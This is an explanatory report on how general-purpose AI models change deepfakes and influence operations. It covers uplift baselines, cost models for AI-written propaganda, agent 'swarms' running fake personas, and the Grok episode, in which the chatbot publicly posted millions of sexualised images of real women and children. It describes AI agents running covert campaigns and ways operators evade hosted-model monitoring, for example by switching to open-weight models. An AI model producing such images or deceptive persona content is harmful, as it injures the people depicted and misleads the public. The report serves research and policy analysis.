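# Deepfakes, disinformation and frontier AI: what general-purpose models change and how to measure it

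## What are deepfakes and influence operations, and what is different about a general-purpose model?

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a real person or event convincingly but falsely. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift beliefs or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Faked photographs and covert propaganda are much older than AI, and the first deepfake tools did one narrow job, such as swapping one face for another. Newer concerns are about general-purpose models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can do many kinds of task. Researchers, AI developers and governments disagree about whether the most capable of these, called frontier models, make public deception worse than the older tools did.

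### The basic terms

Definitions of a deepfake largely agree but differ on borderline cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limit the word to audio and visual content that depicts people saying or doing things they did not, or events that did not occur. Recital 134 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*) also covers objects and places, so long as the result would falsely appear authentic. That leaves room for argument, since a phone camera that merges two shots into one flattering picture also shows a moment that never quite happened. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) warns that the Act's unclear wording could make its exceptions either too broad or too limited. Other cases are clear, such as the poorly made deepfake video that circulated in March 2022, in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr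 Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms.

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive; without that intent, the same content is misinformation. Disinformation does not require AI. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed the claim, although a survey cannot show how much of that belief resulted from the Soviet campaign.

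Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions. Their definition doesn't require the message to be false. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes Claude, gives the example of someone who creates a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and has them all push the same political view for a week. The view might be reasonable, but the operation is still deceptive because one person is posing as a hundred citizens.

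Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and covers any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, such as a doctor showing a patient trial results in favour of a vaccine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weak points. For example, a chatbot might invent a deadline so that a worried customer buys before thinking. The paper treats deception as a special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation slightly differently, by whether the target is fully aware of the influence, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence in practice. This disagreement matters for measurement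 because an experiment that records only how far opinions moved measures persuasion, whether or not manipulation was involved.

Deepfakes and influence operations only partly overlap, and many deepfakes have no political purpose. One estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Goldstein and colleagues cite a fraud in which criminals cloned a company director's voice to steal $35 million, with no attempt to influence the public.

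An influence operation can also share accurate information and lie only about who is behind it. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, ran 48 Twitter accounts that posed as American local newspapers, with handles such as @MilwaukeeVoice (Washington Times, 2018). According to WHYY's *Russian influence campaign sought to exploit Americans’ trust in local news*, the accounts apparently never spread misinformation. They posted real local headlines and built up a readership, perhaps for later use, but Twitter removed them before any such use came to light. *What’s the strategy of Russia’s internet trolls?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, found a similar pattern across the agency's wider network. It examined 556 accounts that had tweeted about 209,000 links between January and November 2016, and found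 less junk news than expected and a reliance on local news sources.

### Two kinds of tool

A specialised generator makes one kind of synthetic media. The classic face-swap program uses a neural network, which learns from examples by adjusting numerical connections. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers that capture pose, expression and lighting, and a decoder rebuilds a face from that list. During training, pictures of two people pass through the same encoder, but each person has a separate decoder. The numbers therefore come to mean the same thing for both people, so putting the list for one person's smile into the other person's decoder produces the second person's face with the first person's smile. In voice cloning, one network similarly reduces a sample of speech to a numerical signature of the speaker, and another turns written text into speech that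 carries the signature. Neither tool supplies the words, picks the audience or delivers the clip.

A general-purpose model has much broader training. Developers feed a very large network billions or trillions of examples of text, and often images and audio, over weeks or months, and then refine it for use. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting system can write, translate, summarise, plan and produce computer code, and often images or sound as well. Goldstein and colleagues compare using such a model to dealing with a remote employee over a text interface, since the same "employee" can sort tweets by sentiment, write new ones and hold a conversation. Developers also add software to models for browsing the web, keeping notes and operating other programs, and call the result an agent.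 An agent can use a specialised generator as one of its tools, so the two technologies may well work together. Anthropic found operators using Claude to create target databases, systems of fake personas and staff employment contracts, none of which a face-swapper can produce.

The line between general-purpose models and specialised generators is blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Sora among general-purpose systems. Both can render almost any scene a user describes, which makes them far more flexible than a face-swapper. But neither drafts a campaign plan or answers a sceptical reader, so it makes more sense to group them with the specialised generators when judging what a model adds to an influence operation.

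### From face swaps to language models

The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the method of training many-layered neural networks, and "fake". It spread in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in, and free face-swap programs soon followed. People had long used Photoshop for image abuse, but the new tools reduced the effort involved. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite a bot on the messaging app Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

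People began to worry about AI-generated text in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI monitored public forums between the first and last releases and found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. The paper acknowledges that this method could not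 detect what a well-resourced state might be doing.

Holding back the large version had limited effect. While OpenAI waited, students at two universities replicated GPT-2, and one group published its model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once the smaller model and its description were public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records both the debate over the episode and continuing support for release in stages. It also describes a less orderly attempt in 2022, when the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company offered hosted access to it.

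By then a more systematic forecast was under way. OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had brought 30 experts together in October 2021, and Goldstein and colleagues published the resulting study in January 2023. They focused on text, which disinformation researchers had studied less than video and which seemed particularly hard to recognise as synthetic. They organised their expectations using a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread. The right-hand column below lists the evidence that can test each expectation, and later sections discuss that evidence.

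| Dimension | Expected change | Reason | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheap text lowers the cost of entry | Documented operations |
| Actors | Firms for hire matter more | Automation gives them an advantage | Documented operations |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Human writing no longer limits volume | Documented operations |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics become cheaper | Operators can try out more messages on one platform before spreading them to others | Comparison of tools at each stage of a campaign |
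| Behaviour | New tactics appear | A chatbot can argue with people one to one | Experiments with conversations |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models make up for an outsider's weak grasp of language and culture | Persuasion experiments |
| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Fresh wording leaves no copied text for investigators to match | Recognition studies and documented operations |

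Goldstein and colleagues had some early demonstrations to draw on. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the state's health programme for people on low incomes, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. In a later experiment researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators, half written by the newer model GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others. Both tests showed that synthetic text could pass as a citizen's, but neither showed that it could change people's minds. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, but much less confident about how. They also left open whether propagandists would do better with a model built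 for persuasion than with a general one.

### Uplift and its baselines

The relevant measure of added risk is uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with a given model than with the best alternative already available. Much of the literature uses the near-synonym "marginal risk". Usefulness alone is a poor measure of added risk, because word processors are also useful to propagandists. Estimates of uplift depend heavily on the alternative chosen for comparison, and three are in common use.

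One baseline for comparison is no AI at all. Anthropic uses this baseline to measure uplift, the additional harm with AI compared with the harm without it. A second is a specialised generator, which is the natural comparison for a faked clip. The third is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall such a model after release and, by default, does not see how people use it.

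The measured uplift from a frontier model can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small team writes 50 slanted articles a week by hand, 900 with a free open-weight model and 1,000 with a frontier model. The frontier model multiplies output by 20 compared with using no AI, but adds only about 11% compared with the open-weight model. If the team instead wants a fake recording of a minister, a voice cloner may already work as well as anything else, so the frontier model's uplift for that task could be zero.

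Each baseline suits a different purpose. For describing how AI has changed propaganda over a decade, the right comparison is a world without AI. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model has to compare it with what would-be abusers can already download, because withholding it denies them only the capability it adds. That added capability shrinks when open-weight models catch up and grows when frontier models improve faster.

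Researchers have often skipped the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different misuses of open models against a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. They found six of the studies incomplete, and the one on disinformation offered no evidence of marginal risk. However, they judged the added risk of non-consensual sexual images considerable even with Photoshop as the baseline, because users can adapt an open model to a specific person and then pass it to people with no skill. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against such baselines.

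### How experiments report effects

Most persuasion experiments compare people who saw AI-written material or talked with a model to a control group that did neither. They report the gap between the groups in percentage points or standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, so expressing the gap this way shows whether it is large relative to the ordinary differences between people.

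In a hypothetical experiment, two groups rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, the group that talked to a chatbot averages 55, and the standard deviation in both is 25. The effect is 5 points on the scale, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions were more tightly bunched, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve with the original standard deviation of 25, the share of people above the midpoint rises from 50% to about 58%, which is 8 percentage points. Researchers use "percentage points" both for a move along a 100-point scale and for a change in the share of people who agree, so they could correctly report the effect of this one experiment as either 5 or 8 percentage points.

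The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven experiments in one table. Its figures include both changes in belief and changes in how often people made errors, so ranking the studies by effect size would be misleading. Because four of the seven had no human persuader for comparison, they measure the AI's effect but not its uplift over a person making the same case.

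## What can a general-purpose model do for a campaign that a specialised generator cannot?

Making a fake picture or recording is only one of the jobs in an influence operation. Somebody also has to find out what the audience cares about, choose a message, set up convincing accounts, answer replies and check whether the campaign is working. Unlike a specialised generator, a general-purpose model can help with all of these jobs, and it doesn't always have to be a frontier model.

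### The stages of a campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulated campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. The table below uses seven.

| Stage | What people had to do | What a specialised generator took over | What a general-purpose model takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the audience | Read posts, polls and local news | Nothing | Summarises large numbers of posts and sorts them by group, topic and mood |
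| Planning | Write the strategy, themes and schedule | Nothing | Drafts and revises plans and staff guidance |
| Building personas and websites | Invent life stories, find photographs, hire web developers | Profile pictures | Writes consistent life stories, builds the site and fills it |
| Producing content | Write, translate and edit each item | The image, cloned voice or altered video | Writes and translates text, scripts a video and can call on a generator to make it |
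| Posting | Post by hand or program simple bots | Nothing | Operates accounts and chooses when and where to post |
| Conversing with targets | Answer each person individually | A false face or voice for a human operator | Reads each reply and answers in character, in many conversations at once |
| Measuring and adapting | Collect figures and rewrite what failed | Nothing | Reads the reactions, compares versions and rewrites them |

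Audience research used to need staff who knew the local language and had time to read, since even with keyword counters someone had to interpret the results. In 2025 researchers obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On a Lawfare podcast, researchers discussed the documents' "Smart Propaganda System", which collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. However, the documents reflect the company's ambitions and may overstate what its system could do.

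Models also help with planning. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate intelligence committee, calls AI help with planning and finding audiences "a significant evolution in the threat". Nobody has measured how much better the resulting plans are. An experienced propagandist can already write a strategy, so models probably help newcomers and people working in an unfamiliar country most.

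Image generators help build personas because an investigator cannot trace a newly generated face to a stolen photograph. But a profile picture is a small part of a believable persona. A general-purpose model can supply the persona's job, home town, opinions and way of writing, and keep them consistent over hundreds of posts. It can also write the code and articles for a news website.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a journalist who interviewed in 2022 for a job at "Cyber Front Z", an outfit apparently linked to the Internet Research Agency. It expected staff to write 200 comments in a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, and a voice cloner could not have done any of that work for them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia that published more articles after it adopted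 generative AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case when it predicts that hybrid operations will arrive before fully automated ones. In these, people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, while AI supplies volume and translation.

AI has helped less with distribution. Musser points out that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them. An agent can take over the routine work of running the accounts, but platforms keep removing them, and even a well-written post reaches nobody if its account is suspended.

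Older bots were particularly weak at conversation because they followed scripts. Software that changes a person's face or voice during a call can disguise a human operator, but the operator still has to decide what to say and can hold only one conversation at a time. A language model can read an objection and respond to it. The persuasion experiments address how far such conversations change people's minds.

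Measuring a campaign's success remains difficult even with a capable model. Likes, shares and replies arrive quickly, so an agent can compare two versions of a message and keep the more popular one. Changes in belief are much harder to observe, and an agent that learns from likes may get better at attracting them without changing what people believe.

### What a usable item costs

Cheap text is useful to a propagandist only if enough of it is good enough to publish. Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, built a cost model around this point. A writer who earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour costs *w*/*L* per post. With a language model, the same person reviews drafts instead of writing them. Let α be how many times faster reviewing is than writing, *c* the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* the share of drafts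 that are usable, if necessary after a light edit. The cost of a usable post is then:

**(*w*/(α*L*) + *c*) / *p***

The model saves money when this figure is lower than *w*/*L*. Because *c* is tiny compared with wages, this is roughly the same as α exceeding 1/*p*. For instance, if reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the operator saves money when more than one draft in four is usable.

Data on propagandists' pay are scarce, so Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations. The range for α, from 2 to 10, came from studies of programmers using AI, since nobody had timed propagandists. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, the language model became worthwhile when 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable,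 a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or a little over two-thirds of its writing costs, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Musser also examined the effect of a hosting company monitoring its model for misuse and banning offenders. Operators must spend staff time getting around each ban. If human writing were the only alternative, and 75% of the model's drafts were usable, the company would need to catch about 4% of outputs to make the model not worth using. But operators can also switch to an open-weight model. If it performs 90% as well as the hosted one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of the 10-million-post campaign. Training a new model just for propaganda is almost never worth the money. In one of Musser's scenarios, it became worthwhile only after about 410 million posts.

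Musser's estimates cover short social media posts, but the formula also works for articles. Suppose a campaign wants 9,000 publishable articles, 450 in each of 20 languages. The following figures are all assumptions, including the model prices:

- Writers earn $10 an hour in every language and need two hours per article.
- Reviewers earn the same and need 20 minutes per draft, so α is 6, the midpoint of Musser's range.
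- 75% of a frontier model's drafts are usable, compared with 60% of an open-weight model's.
- For each draft, the model reads 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and background, and writes 2,000.
- The frontier model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which comes to 6 cents per draft. The open-weight model costs 1 cent per draft in computing.
- Accounts, websites, management and advertising are left out.

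| Method | Drafts | Model cost | Wages | Total | Cost per usable article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid writers | 9,000 | $0 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $20.00 |
| Open-weight model with review | 15,000 | $150 | $50,000 | $50,150 | $5.57 |
| Frontier model with review | 12,000 | $720 | $40,000 | $40,720 | $4.52 |
| Frontier model, everything published unread | 9,000 | $540 | $0 | $540 | $0.08 |

The frontier model with review costs 77% less than the writers, but only 19% less than the open-weight model. The 19% saving depends entirely on the assumption that the frontier model produces a higher share of usable drafts. If the shares were equal, the open-weight model would be slightly cheaper.

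Model prices hardly matter, because wages make up 98% of the cost of the reviewed frontier articles. At the $60 per million tokens that Musser recorded for GPT-4 in 2023, the model cost would rise from $720 to $2,880, and the campaign would still save about 76%. Skipping the review affects the total cost far more. Musser thought that pure automation could suit campaigns meant only to distract people, where the quality of individual posts matters little. Publishing 2,250 unusable articles would do more damage to a campaign trying to pass as a serious newspaper.

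The assumption of equal quality in all 20 languages is also generous. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite evaluations in which models perform much worse in African languages than in English. If only 25% of drafts in a language were usable, each usable article would cost $13.57 and the saving would shrink to about a third. Reviewers for such a language would also be harder to find. Some of the multilingual savings were already available without a general-purpose model, since ordinary translation software could turn one article into 20 rough versions at very little cost.

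### From scripted bots to coordinated agents

Lower costs let an operator do more of the same thing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI agents also make a new kind of campaign possible. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

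They argue that agents differ in kind from older botnets, which gain visibility by having many accounts post or like the same thing so that a platform's ranking system promotes it. This repetition also exposes the botnets, because detection systems look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Human operators can behave more naturally, but only on a few accounts each. Agents could run many accounts and vary how each one behaves.

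If a hundred scripted bots campaigned against a new dam, they would all post the same slogan. In a swarm, one account might complain about the cost, another might describe a flood in its supposed home village, and a third might defend the dam for a week before changing its mind. To a reader, a hundred people would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, and agreement is good evidence only when it is independent. Schroeder and colleagues consider this false consensus especially dangerous because people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it.

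Researchers have observed some of the components. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents given a goal and a list of teammates wrote their own posts, copied what had worked for others and echoed one another. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* describes real Russian and Chinese influence accounts on X that have begun to behave more like people instead of flooding the platform, though this doesn't prove that agents were running them.

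The closest real examples come from a *New York Times* investigation in September 2026, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). US officials and security researchers said groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on open-weight Chinese models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. Officials described this as one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign. They traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies.

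The people who described the campaigns, most of them anonymously, also called them crude. The Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers, were probably the network that Meta removed in August. According to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), that network had 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 followers on Instagram. If the two are the same, a few dozen accounts, far fewer than a swarm of thousands, attracted nearly all the followers on Meta's platforms.

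IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes the description of its work. *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) carried remarks by its co-founder, Maor Sellek, who said the company was doing defensive research. He said it bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement with their comments. A company accused of manipulation has an obvious reason to play down its results. Still, about 9,000 useless accounts show how distribution can limit a campaign that has unlimited text.

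Writing in October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a network of AI personas with different identities.
3. Agents respond to the audience, alter their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision.
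4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work among themselves.

The campaigns in the *Times* investigation went beyond the first level. Opening accounts and coordinating posts with little human help fits the third level, but the published reports do not show whether the agents changed their behaviour in response to their audience. The fourth level is speculative, as are several predictions in the *Science* article, such as swarms that run millions of small tests on their messages, or that stay in a community long enough to change its language and identity. The article presents the harms it predicts for democracy as dependent on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond.

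The four levels also weaken the claim of a sharp break with the past. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues treat persistence, coordination and adaptation as matters of degree, so an operation can become more swarm-like gradually. There seems to be good support for a more modest claim, that agents can combine the numbers of a botnet with some of the variety of a human team. It is not known whether this combination can fool people for months or evade detection systems designed for it.

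### How much the frontier matters

If small downloadable models can run a convincing campaign, controls on frontier models will do little to prevent one. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested part of this possibility with four models that can run on consumer hardware. Three were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, made by Alibaba, Google and Mistral. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser.

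Each model played eight political personas, ranging from far left to far right, with styles such as "empathetic" or "aggressive". The test used 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In one condition the model replied to the original post, and in the other it had to rebut the comment that had won over the original poster. A language model, not human raters, scored the resulting 11,520 replies for how well they matched the persona and its ideology.

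The models stayed in character, with average scores between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5, and never refused. They became more partisan when rebutting someone. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to the original post counted as extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument. The choice of persona made more difference than the choice of model. Most replies missed the requested length of about 300 characters by more than 20%.

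Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are already technically feasible on such hardware. The experiment supports the narrower claim that small models can write short partisan replies in English on demand. It did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone or whether readers took them for human. The models also did not have to open accounts, remember earlier exchanges or adjust a campaign. The scoring model, Alibaba's Qwen, was also one of the four models being scored, although it gave its own replies the lowest average scores for staying in character.

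Another problem with using the study to dismiss frontier models is that it didn't include one. Its finding that persona matters more than model applies to four fairly small systems. A frontier model might have scored about the same, because 4.4 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement, but the test was too easy to reveal other advantages. A frontier model's uplift over a free one is probably small for short replies, but that may not hold for harder tasks.

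Long autonomous work is the clearest candidate for a task where model strength matters, because small errors accumulate. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. If no one corrects mistakes, they complete a 5-step task 95% and 99.5% of the time, but a 100-step task 37% and 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some errors, so these numbers only illustrate the pattern. An operator who wants to leave a campaign running for weeks has much more reason to want the stronger model than one who needs a few hundred comments by the evening.

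A general-purpose model may also help a campaign by writing software. Olejnik argues that the remaining obstacle to automated campaigns is the work of connecting the model to memory, decision rules and social media accounts. Strong coding models reduce this programming work. Stronger models may also be better at sustained conversation. A persona that talks to the same person for a month has to remember what it said about its family and deal with unexpected questions, whereas Olejnik's models wrote one reply at a time.

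Evidence from real operations is mixed on how much a stronger model helps. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, scams and hacking. The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one case involved the company's strongest class, Fable and Mythos. This suggests that much misuse doesn't need the best model, although price, access and safeguards could also explain the pattern. The crude agent campaigns in the *Times* investigation used open-weight models, and it is unclear how much a better model would have helped.

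Operators may also choose open-weight models for reasons other than quality. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the *Times* that these models allow a new level of autonomy because no company can shut them down. Yet some operators keep using hosted models despite the risk of exposure. Musser plausibly suggests that propagandists do not always look for the cheapest or most capable tool. Deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and Musser suspects that ease of use affects adoption more than capability does.

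Open-weight models can also be large. Olejnik notes that by 2025 developers had released some with up to about a trillion parameters, which a well-funded group could run on its own machines. A frontier model therefore offers such a group less uplift than it offers an individual with one computer.

An operator can also use a frontier model for the difficult work of building the software and a small local model to write the thousands of daily posts. The frontier model's developer would then see a programming project, which might look ordinary, and none of the propaganda.

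## Have general-purpose models made deepfakes easier to make or harder to recognise?

General-purpose models have made some deepfakes, particularly sexual images of real people, far easier to make and share. Since 2023, developers have built image, voice and video generation into assistants that people already use for other things. An influence operator can pair a language model with a separate voice cloner or face-swapper, but most people would not go to that trouble. It is less clear whether general-purpose models have made fakes harder to recognise, because specialised generators improved over the same years and recognition studies rarely compare the two types of model.

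### From separate tools to one assistant

When OpenAI connected its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, the language model turned a user's request into a detailed description and passed it to the generator. In March 2025 the company switched to GPT-4o, which produced the image itself. Because one network handles both words and pictures, it can use an uploaded photograph, the earlier conversation and a new instruction together. Older voice assistants chained three programs to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud, while newer models take in and produce sound directly. Video has mostly stayed with separate models such as Google's Veo, but people can use Veo in the Gemini app.

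General-purpose models now contribute to fake media in three ways:

| Contribution | What the user supplies | Products that offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating media | A description | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI for images; Gemini and Grok also for video |
| Editing a photograph | A picture and an instruction in ordinary words | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Writing scripts or driving a generator | A goal, and access to the generator | All of these, Claude, and open-weight models that can use tools |

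Midjourney and free open-weight generators could already produce invented scenes, so a general-purpose assistant mostly saves time there. A model can write a better script for a fake phone call, but the sound still depends on the voice cloner. Photo editing has changed the most. Convincingly altering a particular person's picture used to require Photoshop skills or a dedicated program, and now a one-sentence instruction can be enough.

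### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can mention Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photographs of real people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge of interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine.

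Conger and colleagues, writing in the *New York Times*, estimated how many of these images were sexualised. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total.

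The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children. Its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had consented, so its 3 million is not a count of victims.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few observed cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate rather than the minimum. The Center also did not establish which images were illegal. Even the low end of the range would be a very large number for one product to publish in 11 days.

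A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), examined users' requests as well as Grok's output. The researchers collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X had tightened its rules. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with retrievable images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

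The drop from 65% to 3% does not measure how well X's restrictions worked, because the Center counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok fulfilled. Neither study covered what people made privately in Grok's own app. The later study does show that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks and that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model that assigned these roles matched human judgement only 52% of the time.

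On 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues (others give the 9th), X limited Grok image creation on its platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it added more restrictions and said Grok's X account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app or website. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents, which argued that the paid tier had made money from the feature without addressing the risk. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

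Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to decide. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case in January and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October the case reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom has narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X fixed a fault that had let some users see pornography without proving their age.

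The European Commission opened its own investigation early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle described the case as still open on 3 December and found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents reported by the *Washington Post* and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

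### What Grok added to "nudify" apps

Dedicated apps and websites that undress people in photographs existed long before Grok could do it. Fontana and colleagues cite one study of 20 such websites and another of 29 apps. They describe the older process as four separate steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining a photograph of the target, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the tool and often the photograph were already on the platform. Generating the image also published it, and the target could find it in the replies to her own post.

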